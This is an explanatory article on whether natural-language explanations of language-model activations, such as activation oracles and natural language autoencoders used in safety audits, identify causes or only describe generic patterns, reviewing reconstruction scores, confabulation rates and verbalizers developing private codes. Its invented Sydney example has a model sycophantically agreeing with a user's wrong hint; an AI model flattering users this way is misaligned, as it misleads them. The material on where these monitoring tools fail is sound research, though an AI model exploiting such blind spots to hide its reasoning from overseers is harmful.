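# Do natural-language explanations of model activations identify causes or only describe generic answer patterns?

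## What is a natural-language explanation of an activation, and what would make it causal?

A natural-language explanation of an activation is a short English description, written by one language model, of another model's internal state. Researchers want these descriptions because a model's output leaves out most of the processing that produced it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, read such explanations during its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the method to the public as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Whether the explanations do this is an open question. An explanation may identify what led the model to its output, or it may only describe a pattern common to many outputs, such as "the model is refusing" or "the model is about to answer yes".

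### From an activation to a sentence

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long, from the previous layer's vectors. These vectors are called activations. An activation can carry information about its own token and everything earlier in the text. The target model is the model whose activations the researcher wants to understand.

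An activation is a vector of several thousand numbers, which people can't read directly. Older tools turn it into a score or a list of labelled components that a specialist must interpret, while a verbalizer turns it into prose. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher runs the target model on some text, copies an activation from a chosen layer and token, and inserts it into a second model, the verbalizer, in place of its internal representation of a word in its prompt. The verbalizer, which is often a copy of the target model, then continues in ordinary language.

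The methods fall into three families. Patchscopes and the similar SelfIE insert the activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and treat what the model writes next as a description of the activation. Neither needs training when the target and verbalizer are the same model. LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Activation Oracles*, extend LatentQA to any question a user asks. For example, the user might supply activations from a film review and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?" In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the verbalizer describes the activation without being asked a question. In the version from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the verbalizer writes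 four or five short snippets, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those snippets alone.

All these methods use only a small part of the model's computation. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model and tested them on the halfway layer. The main NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues each read a single layer, about two thirds of the way through, one token at a time. An explanation that begins "the model is considering" is therefore based on activations from one layer at one token.

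In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied an NLA to the activation at the line break after it. The explanation begins with the label "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and later includes possible next lines, such as "Because that's what rabbits do". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the researchers concluded that the activation represents a plan to end the line with "rabbit".

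The same explanation quotes a line about wearing a white jacket that does not appear in the prompt. It also gives "rabbit" as the last word of a text that ended in "it". A single explanation can contain a correct remark about genre, a good guess about the output and two confabulations, all in the same confident tone. The word "plan" is the researchers' own. The snippets describe a joke and its likely completions, and a human reader had to infer from them why the model wrote that line.

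### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose that a user asks a model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and adds, "I'm fairly sure it is." The model answers yes, which is wrong. A verbalizer reads the activation on the last token before the answer and writes: "The user believes Sydney is the capital; agreement comes next." A reader could take any of four claims from this invented explanation:

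1. The text contained the hint.
2. The activation encodes the hint.
3. The model used the hint.
4. Without the hint, the output would have been different.

The list starts with the claim that is easiest to check and ends with the one an auditor usually cares about. Evidence for an earlier claim does not support the later ones.

To find out whether the text contained the hint, it is enough to read the text. No activation comes into it.

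An activation encodes the hint if someone can recover the hint from the vector. The standard tool for testing this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance. If a probe can tell prompts with the hint from prompts without it, the activation encodes the hint. A verbalizer's sentence is weaker evidence than a probe's success, because a verbalizer is a full language model and can add information of its own. It may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then comment on that text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls a text-inversion confound. It may also make inferences that the target model did not. Anthropic's introduction to activation oracles describes a hypothetical target model that has registered various facts about a user without combining them to predict that the user is Irish; an oracle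 could combine them itself and report the result as the model's belief. In the Sydney case, a verbalizer might use its own information about Canberra to write that the target model recognizes the user's mistake, even though the target model does not.

Finding out whether the model used the hint requires intervening on the activation. Steering adds a vector to an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with the one from another run, here a run of the same question without the hint. If the answer then changes to no, the model was using the information at that point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5 as its standard. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and an analysis of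 its internal components suggested that it had used Texas as an intermediate step. When the experimenters suppressed the component for Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered Sacramento. The swap should have made no difference if the Texas component had played no part in the computation.

The last claim concerns the prompt. A counterfactual prompt edit changes one feature of the prompt to see whether the output changes. Here, the researcher deletes "I'm fairly sure it is" and asks again. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so one rerun proves little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sample 30 responses for each version of a prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30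 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". That is good evidence that the names affected the answer, and it required no access to the model's activations.

A model can use a hint even if its output would have been the same without it. Suppose the model already takes Sydney for the capital, so it answers yes with or without the hint. Steering the activation towards "the user doubts it" might still produce a no, in which case the answer does depend on what the model represents about the user's opinion. It is also possible that deleting the hint changes the answer but patching the one activation that the verbalizer read does not, because the hint reached the output through a different layer or token. An explanation of that activation could then be right about the hint's effect but wrong about where it took place.

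Researchers have sometimes tested one of these claims with materials that seem suited to testing another. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had shown a model about thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the correct option or always marked a wrong one, and asked whether NLA explanations reported which it was. This is a fact about the text, so a verbalizer could do well on the test simply by describing the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing used similar materials, but marked the correct option in thirty questions and a wrong option in the thirty-first. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether the answer changed. They then had a judge model try to tell from the explanation whether the mark had influenced the model.

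In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) sorts the possible truths in a similar way: truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole process that produces the model's output, including the model's plans and intentions. He argues that only truths about the input can be checked without access to the model's knowledge, because anyone can read the transcript. The counterfactual claim doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it goes beyond the transcript but anyone who can rerun the model can test it.

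In practice, explanations seldom contain explicit causal claims. Karvonen and colleagues collected cases in which editing a feature of the prompt was known to change the model's behavior, then examined the NLA explanations for those cases. The explanations almost always described the feature and almost always described the behavior, but according to a judge model, they contained an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior in only 0.6% of cases. Readers who take a cause from an NLA explanation have therefore usually inferred it themselves.

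### Causal and generic are two separate questions

Here, an explanation is causal when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies a state and a part that characterizes it. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second hints at how Texas entered the computation. A reader given only the first would know that Texas was active but not why.

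A generic explanation fits most cases with the same kind of output, so it doesn't explain why this case came out as it did. A specific explanation names a feature of the case and implies that the output would differ without it, though this may be false.

Denamganaï offers a measure that helps make this precise. If an account is true of a share μ of all activations, its informativeness is −log μ. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is 0. If one activation in fifty comes from a refusal, "The model is refusing" scores −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. But someone who asks why a model refused a request already knows that it refused, so the relevant comparison is with other refusals. The account is true of all of them, so it scores 0. Whether an explanation is generic therefore depends on which cases the reader is trying to tell apart, and for explanations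 of outputs, those cases should all have the same output.

The measure does not show whether an explanation identifies a cause, because an explanation can be true of very few activations and still name something the output did not depend on.

Nor does a causal explanation have to be specific. Imagine that a user asks how to kill a frozen Python process, and that the model refuses. Imagine further that the model has one general refusal state, active whenever it declines anything, and that suppressing this state makes it comply. "The model is in its refusal state" would then be a causal explanation of the highest quality by the standard of intervention. It would also be word for word the explanation of every other refusal, and the puzzled user would learn nothing about what was wrong with the question. The four combinations look like this, with invented explanations and invented results:

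| | Generic: fits nearly every refusal | Specific: names a feature of this request |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | "The model is in its refusal state." Suppressing the state ends the refusal, as it would end any other. | "The model takes 'kill' for violence." With "stop" in place of "kill", it answers. |
| **Not causal** | "The model is writing formal, polite English." A change of tone leaves the refusal in place. | "The request is about Python." With another programming language in the prompt, it still refuses. |

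The two explanations in the causal row can both be true. In the imagined case, the word "kill" triggers the refusal state, which produces the refusal, so removing either one gets the user an answer. Ending the refusal by suppressing the state therefore doesn't identify the trigger, because suppression would have worked just as well if the trigger had been "frozen", the user's tone, or a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation).

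The same holds for the wrong answer about Sydney. A verbalizer might report that the model is about to answer yes, and steering against that state might reliably produce a no. The report would be true and the state would be causal, but the same report would apply whether the model was sycophantically agreeing with the user's hint or had learned that Sydney is the capital. Asking again without the hint would distinguish the two cases.

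## What does training reward an explanation for?

Training adjusts a verbalizer until its text scores well on some measure, and what a reader can infer from the text depends on that measure. An activation oracle scores well when it gives an answer the researchers already had. An NLA's verbalizer scores well when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its text. Neither score includes a check on whether a sentence names the cause of the target model's output, so a sentence that gets the cause wrong may still score well.

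### Activation oracles learn answers that the text supplies

To train an activation oracle, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they know. Karvonen and colleagues assembled about a million examples from three kinds of task.

The system-prompt examples came from synthetic conversations in which the assistant had instructions to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, or to work under some constraint. The oracle received activations from part of the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The classification examples came from seven datasets of labelled text, which the researchers turned into yes/no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. For the context-prediction examples, which needed no labels, the researchers gave the oracle the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and trained it to write up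 to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

In each of these tasks, the right answer is a fact about the text. A film review is positive whether or not the target model uses its tone, and the oracle gets the same credit either way. This is true even of predicting the tokens that come next, because the oracle had to predict the tokens in the document or recorded conversation, which may differ from those the target model would have written. Karvonen and colleagues mention training on the target model's own output as a possible improvement.

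Training relies on text for a practical reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train a verbalizer this way only on data for which they can find out what the activations encode. They can learn what instructions the assistant had by reading the system prompt. But to label a million examples with the causes of the model's outputs, they would have to run an intervention or a set of edited prompts for each one.

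Oracles also pick up habits from their training examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles first to reproduce up to 50 tokens of preceding text and then to answer questions. After two or three million examples of the first task, oracles in one test ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead. Scores also shifted by as much as 10% when the researchers reworded a question. The question "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" already contains an explanation, and an oracle can build a plausible answer around it. The oracle is unlikely to decline, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles frequently answer even when confidence is low.

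The same oracles, though trained on facts about the text, sometimes named a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say, which is evidence that their skill carried over to a new task. We cannot tell from the training whether it also carries over to identifying causes.

### How researchers train an NLA

NLA training doesn't require questions or labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model: a full copy, called the verbalizer, and a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, called the reconstructor. The reconstructor takes the verbalizer's explanation as input, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The researchers rescale all activations to length 1, so only their direction matters.

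Unmodified copies do not work because the verbalizer was never trained on later-layer activations in place of words, and it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore warm-start both copies. They cut documents off at random points, take the activation at the last token before the cut, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the text up to that point. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

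Claude never sees the activations. It is prompted to give the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what that model must be "thinking about". For a passage about a 1519 purge at the Korean court that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the fragment "creates immediate syntactic requirement" and that the name had to be completed before a new clause could begin. NLA explanations are full of similar phrases, in which a word "requires" a noun or a sentence "sets up" a conclusion. The verbalizer learned these phrases from another model's guesses about a text, though a reader could take them for reports of a mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases that they did not study carefully. They observe that the style of the summaries persists through the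 rest of training.

After the warm start, the researchers train the two copies together. For an activation h, the verbalizer samples an explanation z, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ. The loss is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². For the reconstructor, this is ordinary regression. Each step changes its weights so that the same text would give an estimate closer to h.

The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it samples, so the researchers train it by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as the reward. For the open models, they sample a group of explanations of the same activation and compare their rewards. Suppose three explanations lead to errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.17. The average is 0.13, so the update makes the first two explanations more likely and the third less likely. The update would be the same even if the third explanation were the only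 true one.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's language from drifting. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and training trades the reward off against this distance. Without some restraint, the two copies could settle on text that the reconstructor can use but people can't read. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The warm start and the penalty keep NLA explanations in readable English. Both pull the verbalizer towards Claude's way of describing a text, but neither favours a true sentence over a false one in the same style.

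### The fraction of variance explained

Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the variance, which is also the error from always guessing h̄, whatever the explanation. If the average error is 0.12 and the variance is 0.40, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40, or 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the explanations helped no more than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 from the warm start alone and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

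If an explanation is true of every activation, such as "the model is processing text", the reconstructor can do no better than output the average activation, which gives an FVE of zero. Explanations that sort activations into broad groups can score much higher. When an explanation identifies only the group, the reconstructor's best output is the average of that group, and the FVE equals the share of the variance that lies between groups. For example, if differences between kinds of document accounted for 0.20 of a total variance of 0.40, explanations that named only the kind of document would reach an FVE of 0.50. "The model is refusing" could raise the FVE in the same way, by separating refusals from everything else, though it does not help anyone tell one refusal from another.

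The formula can also undervalue a cause. In the Sydney example, suppose 0.004 of the variance of 0.40 comes from whether a hint like the user's is present. Reporting the hint perfectly would then raise the FVE by about 0.01, even if the hint determined the answer. Squared error weights a feature by how much it changes the activations, which may have little to do with how much it affects the output.

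An explanation also earns no reward for true information that narrows down the possible activations without changing their average. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, illustrate this with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before and the expected squared error stays at 2. In general, the lowest error a reconstructor can reach is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations compatible with the explanation. For instance, if "the user is right" and "the user is wrong" lay in opposite directions, a verbalizer could gain nothing by reporting only that the model had reached a verdict.

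### Identifying a state without saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld object more generally that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text that distinguishes it from other activations, even if the text doesn't say what the activation does. They imagine an explanation that first lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list locates the state, so the reconstructor doesn't need the second clause, which says what the state is for.

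In the limiting case, the list of words already gives the reconstructor all it needs. Deleting the second clause would then make the reconstruction no worse. Replacing it with a false clause, such as one saying that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only by as much as the new wording shifted the estimated vector. If that shift were small, the false version would do as well as the true one. The score therefore ranks the true, shortened and false versions only by how accurate their reconstructions are. An intervention on the state could distinguish them, because only the true clause correctly predicts what the model will do when the state changes.

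They connect this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition on knowledge, that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. A reader who accepts the clause about softening bad news because of the reconstruction score does not meet this condition, since a false clause could have come with the same score and the reader would have accepted it instead.

This seems right as a claim about what the score can certify, but it does not imply that the causal clauses in NLA explanations are usually false, or that training never favors true ones. The example assumes that the causal clause adds nothing to the reconstruction, which may not hold for real activations. Suppose a model at the end of a line of verse already represents the rhyming word it will use to end the next line. The explanation "About to end the next line with 'rabbit'" describes the state's role and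 also identifies the state efficiently. When a state's role is reflected in the vector, a true description of the role should tend to score better than a false one. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Defenders of NLAs can also point out that descriptive words affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, or "rewarded" to "penalized", the reconstruction changed enough for them to steer the target model with the difference. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the edited word selects a different region of activation space, which shows only that the word designates some state. It took steering to find out whether that state has the role the word suggests, because a word that selected the same region but misdescribed it would have scored just as well.

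Their answer holds, but the reconstructor is still useful. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a causal clause in an explanation and comparing the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. If the reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can use the difference as a vector to steer the model, then check whether the model's behavior supports or contradicts the clause.

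### Changing one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much individual claims in an explanation affect reconstruction. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation and judge them against the text. They then removed one claim at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Removing a true claim increased the error more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one related to the text increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

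All the claims in this test were about the input text, so the result doesn't bear directly on claims about what the model is planning or why it is about to refuse. In Šekrst and Geld's terms, the researchers deleted identifying clauses but no characterizing ones.

Šekrst and Geld also argue that the ordering fits a score that measures closeness. If the score measured truth, they say, false claims would count the same whether or not they were related to the text. But related false claims might instead matter to the reconstruction because they contain some truth. For example, one NLA explanation stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that did not appear there. The claim was false, but it implied something true about the subject, and deleting it also removed that true information. On either interpretation, a sentence can help the reconstruction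 even when its specific assertion is false.

The judge's verdicts on the Opus 4.6 explanations fit this pattern. The judge accepted 64% of claims about the theme of a text, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

In one test, reconstruction depended mostly on an explanation's general subject, not on its specific claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and replaced specific claims in its explanations with false alternatives, one at a time, instead of deleting them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, the original explanations scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. Paraphrasing an explanation left the score largely intact, but masking its content words made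 the score collapse.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method detected a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation was known to encode it. Dingeto also found that linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so many of the details may be missing from the activation. This suggests that some confabulation arises because the warm start trains the verbalizer to include quotations and specific details, and the verbalizer makes them up when the activation doesn't contain them, with little effect on its score.

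Denamganaï tested this on 40 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to explain one activation from each. To choose among candidate explanations for an activation, he used the reconstructor to convert each candidate into a vector and picked the one whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation.

In one set of lineups, the activation's own explanation was compared with eight explanations of activations from other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. In another set, it was compared with near-copies in which a model had falsified a single claim. For one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright" in one of the explanation's nine claims. The original won 60.2% of the comparisons with near-copies, where chance is 50%. With 35 usable conversations, the standard error was 6.7 percentage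 points and the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The reconstructor has trouble telling true claims from false ones because falsifying a claim barely changes its error. Its estimate is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Substituting another conversation's explanation adds 23.86 degrees to that error on average, a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78, and falsifying one claim adds only 0.06. An explanation can therefore be penalized more for an accurate paraphrase than for a false claim. When random word swaps did not reliably change a claim, the original explanation beat the altered one between 48% and 51% of the time. This hints that the reconstructor responds a little to meaning, but the evidence is thin.

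The lineups fit Šekrst and Geld's argument well, though they cover a single NLA and, like the deletion test, only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. They also depend on the verbalizer's original explanation being true, which is doubtful. When Lek and colleagues checked Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B against the source texts, 92.6% of its assertions were unsupported or contradicted. If the claim that Denamganaï's rewriting model changed was already false, the lineup compared two false claims, and there was no reason for the original to win. The 60.2% figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor does when exactly one of the two claims is true. In other ways the setup favored the reconstructor, which had trained with the verbalizer and could compare each candidate with the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

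The reconstructor might still rely on conventions that only the two copies share, so that "trademark" encodes something other than what it means to us. Denamganaï tested this by having an outside model reword the explanations. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found only small losses in FVE when they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French. The words in these NLAs' explanations therefore seem to carry roughly their ordinary meanings.

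In simpler settings, however, training can produce private codes. Dingeto built artificial stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer came to use false wording that the reconstructor depended on. Some of this wording concerned a part of the template that the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have held the answer. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, most of the dependence on false wording disappeared, while the dependence on true claims remained. The training objective permits such codes, though no one has reported them in a released NLA.

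### What training keeps and what it removes

Reinforcement learning might still correct the content of the verbalizer's explanations, even if the warm start sets their style. One group of researchers tested this by retraining the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changing only Claude's summaries.

In the simplest experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the full run, it had disappeared from all of them. Claude was then asked to work a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. This is probably because the verbalizer had a limit of 150 tokens, and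 a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

Training removes text that fits every case equally. This result doesn't extend to a sentence that fits every refusal, because such a sentence appears for some activations and not others, so it can help to rebuild them. Training removed the reference to Carthage because it was repeated in every explanation, not because it was false. A true sentence repeated that way would have been just as useless to the reconstructor.

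The last experiment in the series tests whether false explanations can still be useful. The researchers told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false in every statement. After the warm start, the NLA trained on these had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning it had reached 0.68, against 0.70. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the text. For the normal NLA, the figure fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% after it. Two NLAs can thus have nearly the same FVE even when one is about ten times as likely as the other to make a true claim.

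The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training configuration. The false summaries were also partly accurate, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to get everything wrong. These quotes may have been enough to give the reconstructor a good start.

A separate study of the released NLA for Google's open model Gemma 3 12B supports this suspicion. Almost all its explanations have three parts: a sentence on the kind of document, a sentence that quotes and interprets the context, and a sentence on the final token. Deleting the final part increased the reconstruction error much more than deleting the other two together. Similarly, in the Carthage experiments, an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. A reader who wants to know why a model acted as it did will probably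 look to the broader description of the situation, but the reconstruction score depends mostly on the description of the final token.

In the same Gemma explanations, the sentence on the kind of document began with "Structured" in 80% of cases from chat sessions and 7% of cases from other text. The word can help a reconstructor tell a chat from a web page, but someone trying to understand a particular chat learns almost nothing from it.

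Reinforcement learning made explanations more specific to their texts, so training does not reward only vague descriptions. Lek and colleagues tested this by comparing explanations of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model answered questions such as "Who lent the book?" from an explanation alone. They measured how much higher the judge's log-probability for the right answer was with the explanation of the right text than with that of the similar one. Before reinforcement learning, the difference was between 0.6 and 1.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), depending on the target model. Within a few hundred updates, it rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats, which means the right answer was roughly 3 to 11 times as likely with the matching explanation.

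Training also made the explanations less reliable. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects. The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The difference could come from the target models, the training settings or the way the judges counted. Neither group's measure fell, although one might expect it to, because true claims contribute more to the reconstruction than false ones.

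One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how an explanation can become more informative and less accurate at the same time. The text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation gave his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two other invented names. A reader could learn from this that the text was revealing someone's real name, which is quite specific, but would get the name wrong.

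Across the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of assertions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a judge that saw only the explanations could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The percentages of unsupported claims measure agreement with the source text, so a correct statement about a plan that the model had formed, but that the text did not imply, would presumably count as unsupported too. But many of the errors are plain mistakes, like the singer's name.

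Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, called Flow-NLA. Their reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. This addresses the problem of the four directions. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" rules out "up" and improves the estimate, so it now earns a reward. On the three models they tried, explanations kept much of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims grew less and there were fewer writing defects. However, the reward still depends on predicting the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that it may still favor unsupported wording.

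Causal claims would affect the score only if the training data included the results of interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a verbalizer on several tasks at once, including predicting the outcome of patching experiments. Its score would then drop if it named a cause but patching showed that the output did not depend on it.

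## Do explanations say anything that the prompt does not already show?

Researchers train activation oracles mostly on facts about the text, so an oracle's answer can be correct without adding anything to what the prompt already shows. A verbalizer is worth running if it conveys what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model or reading its input. A verbalizer can seem to convey such information when it does not.

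A verbalizer may be answering from input text that it has recovered from the activation, which is called text inversion, or from its own knowledge. These two confounds can easily combine. Given an activation from "My name is Mohammad Aziz", a verbalizer might recover the name, guess that a man with that name comes from Pakistan, and report Pakistan as something the target model represents.

### Doing as well without activations

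Li and colleagues released the first version of their study in September 2025 and a longer one in 2026. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts the activation of a single token, and the trained LatentQA verbalizer, which receives the activations of every token at one layer. The target models were the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and each verbalized its own activations.

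The questions came from earlier papers on these methods. For example, the target model reads a phrase such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer has to complete "The official currency of" using only the activations. Other questions are about an athlete's sport or position, a food's country, a product's maker or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if it appears in the first 20 tokens.

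For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the phrase and the question as text, without activations. On Llama, this baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LatentQA beat the baseline on one group of questions, those asked of Llama about athletes, but lost by a larger margin on questions about which countries foods come from.

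These scores are consistent with LatentQA using activations. It never received the phrase, so it must have got New Zealand from them. But the fact that New Zealand uses the dollar could have come from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's weights. The target and the verbalizer are copies of one model, so the score would be the same either way. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a verbalizer conveys privileged information.

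Li and colleagues then tested how much of the input text could be recovered from its activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, the model reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Its best score from a single activation was 13. Those copies kept the general structure of the text but changed the details, so that "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

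An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from these reconstructions. With reconstructions from the full set of activations, it averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question, again equal to LatentQA. Reconstructing the text and then reading it is therefore enough to explain LatentQA's average, though this doesn't prove that LatentQA works that way. The explanation is weaker for methods that read one token, because answers based on reconstructions from a single activation matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks and fell well short on athletes and stars.

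The wording of the question can also supply the answer. When the researchers reworded the question about the New Zealand coin to state that the official currency must be the shekel, LatentQA answered that it "is indeed the Shekel". When they suggested only that it might be the forint, LatentQA correctly answered the New Zealand dollar.

### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

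Li and colleagues separated information stored in the target from information stored in the verbalizer by training the target on facts that were not in the verbalizer's training data. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the target on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. They then gave the target the words "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer for that person's attributes.

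The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so a reader could guess many of them. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the attributes at random. In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are invented words. These are the scores on country of origin with Llama:

| Version | Example of what the target learned | LatentQA, from activations | Ordinary model, from the name |
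|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LatentQA scored twice as high as a model that saw the name. Li and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the ordinary model often using up its 20 tokens before reaching an answer. But when the name no longer hinted at the country, LatentQA's score fell almost to zero. On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on all six attributes.

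The researchers also scored the answers for the shuffled target against the original, stereotypical countries, and LatentQA got 0.94. The target had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz is French, but LatentQA nearly always gave the country that suited the name. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge. Fine-tuning may also have left the old association in place, so that the activation still encoded Pakistan. In either case, the answer would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the target had learned about Aziz.

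Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But the researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer. When they gave an ordinary model the name and the same number of attempts, it scored 0.19 on both. Most of the apparent success came from guessing repeatedly among a few popular sports and games.

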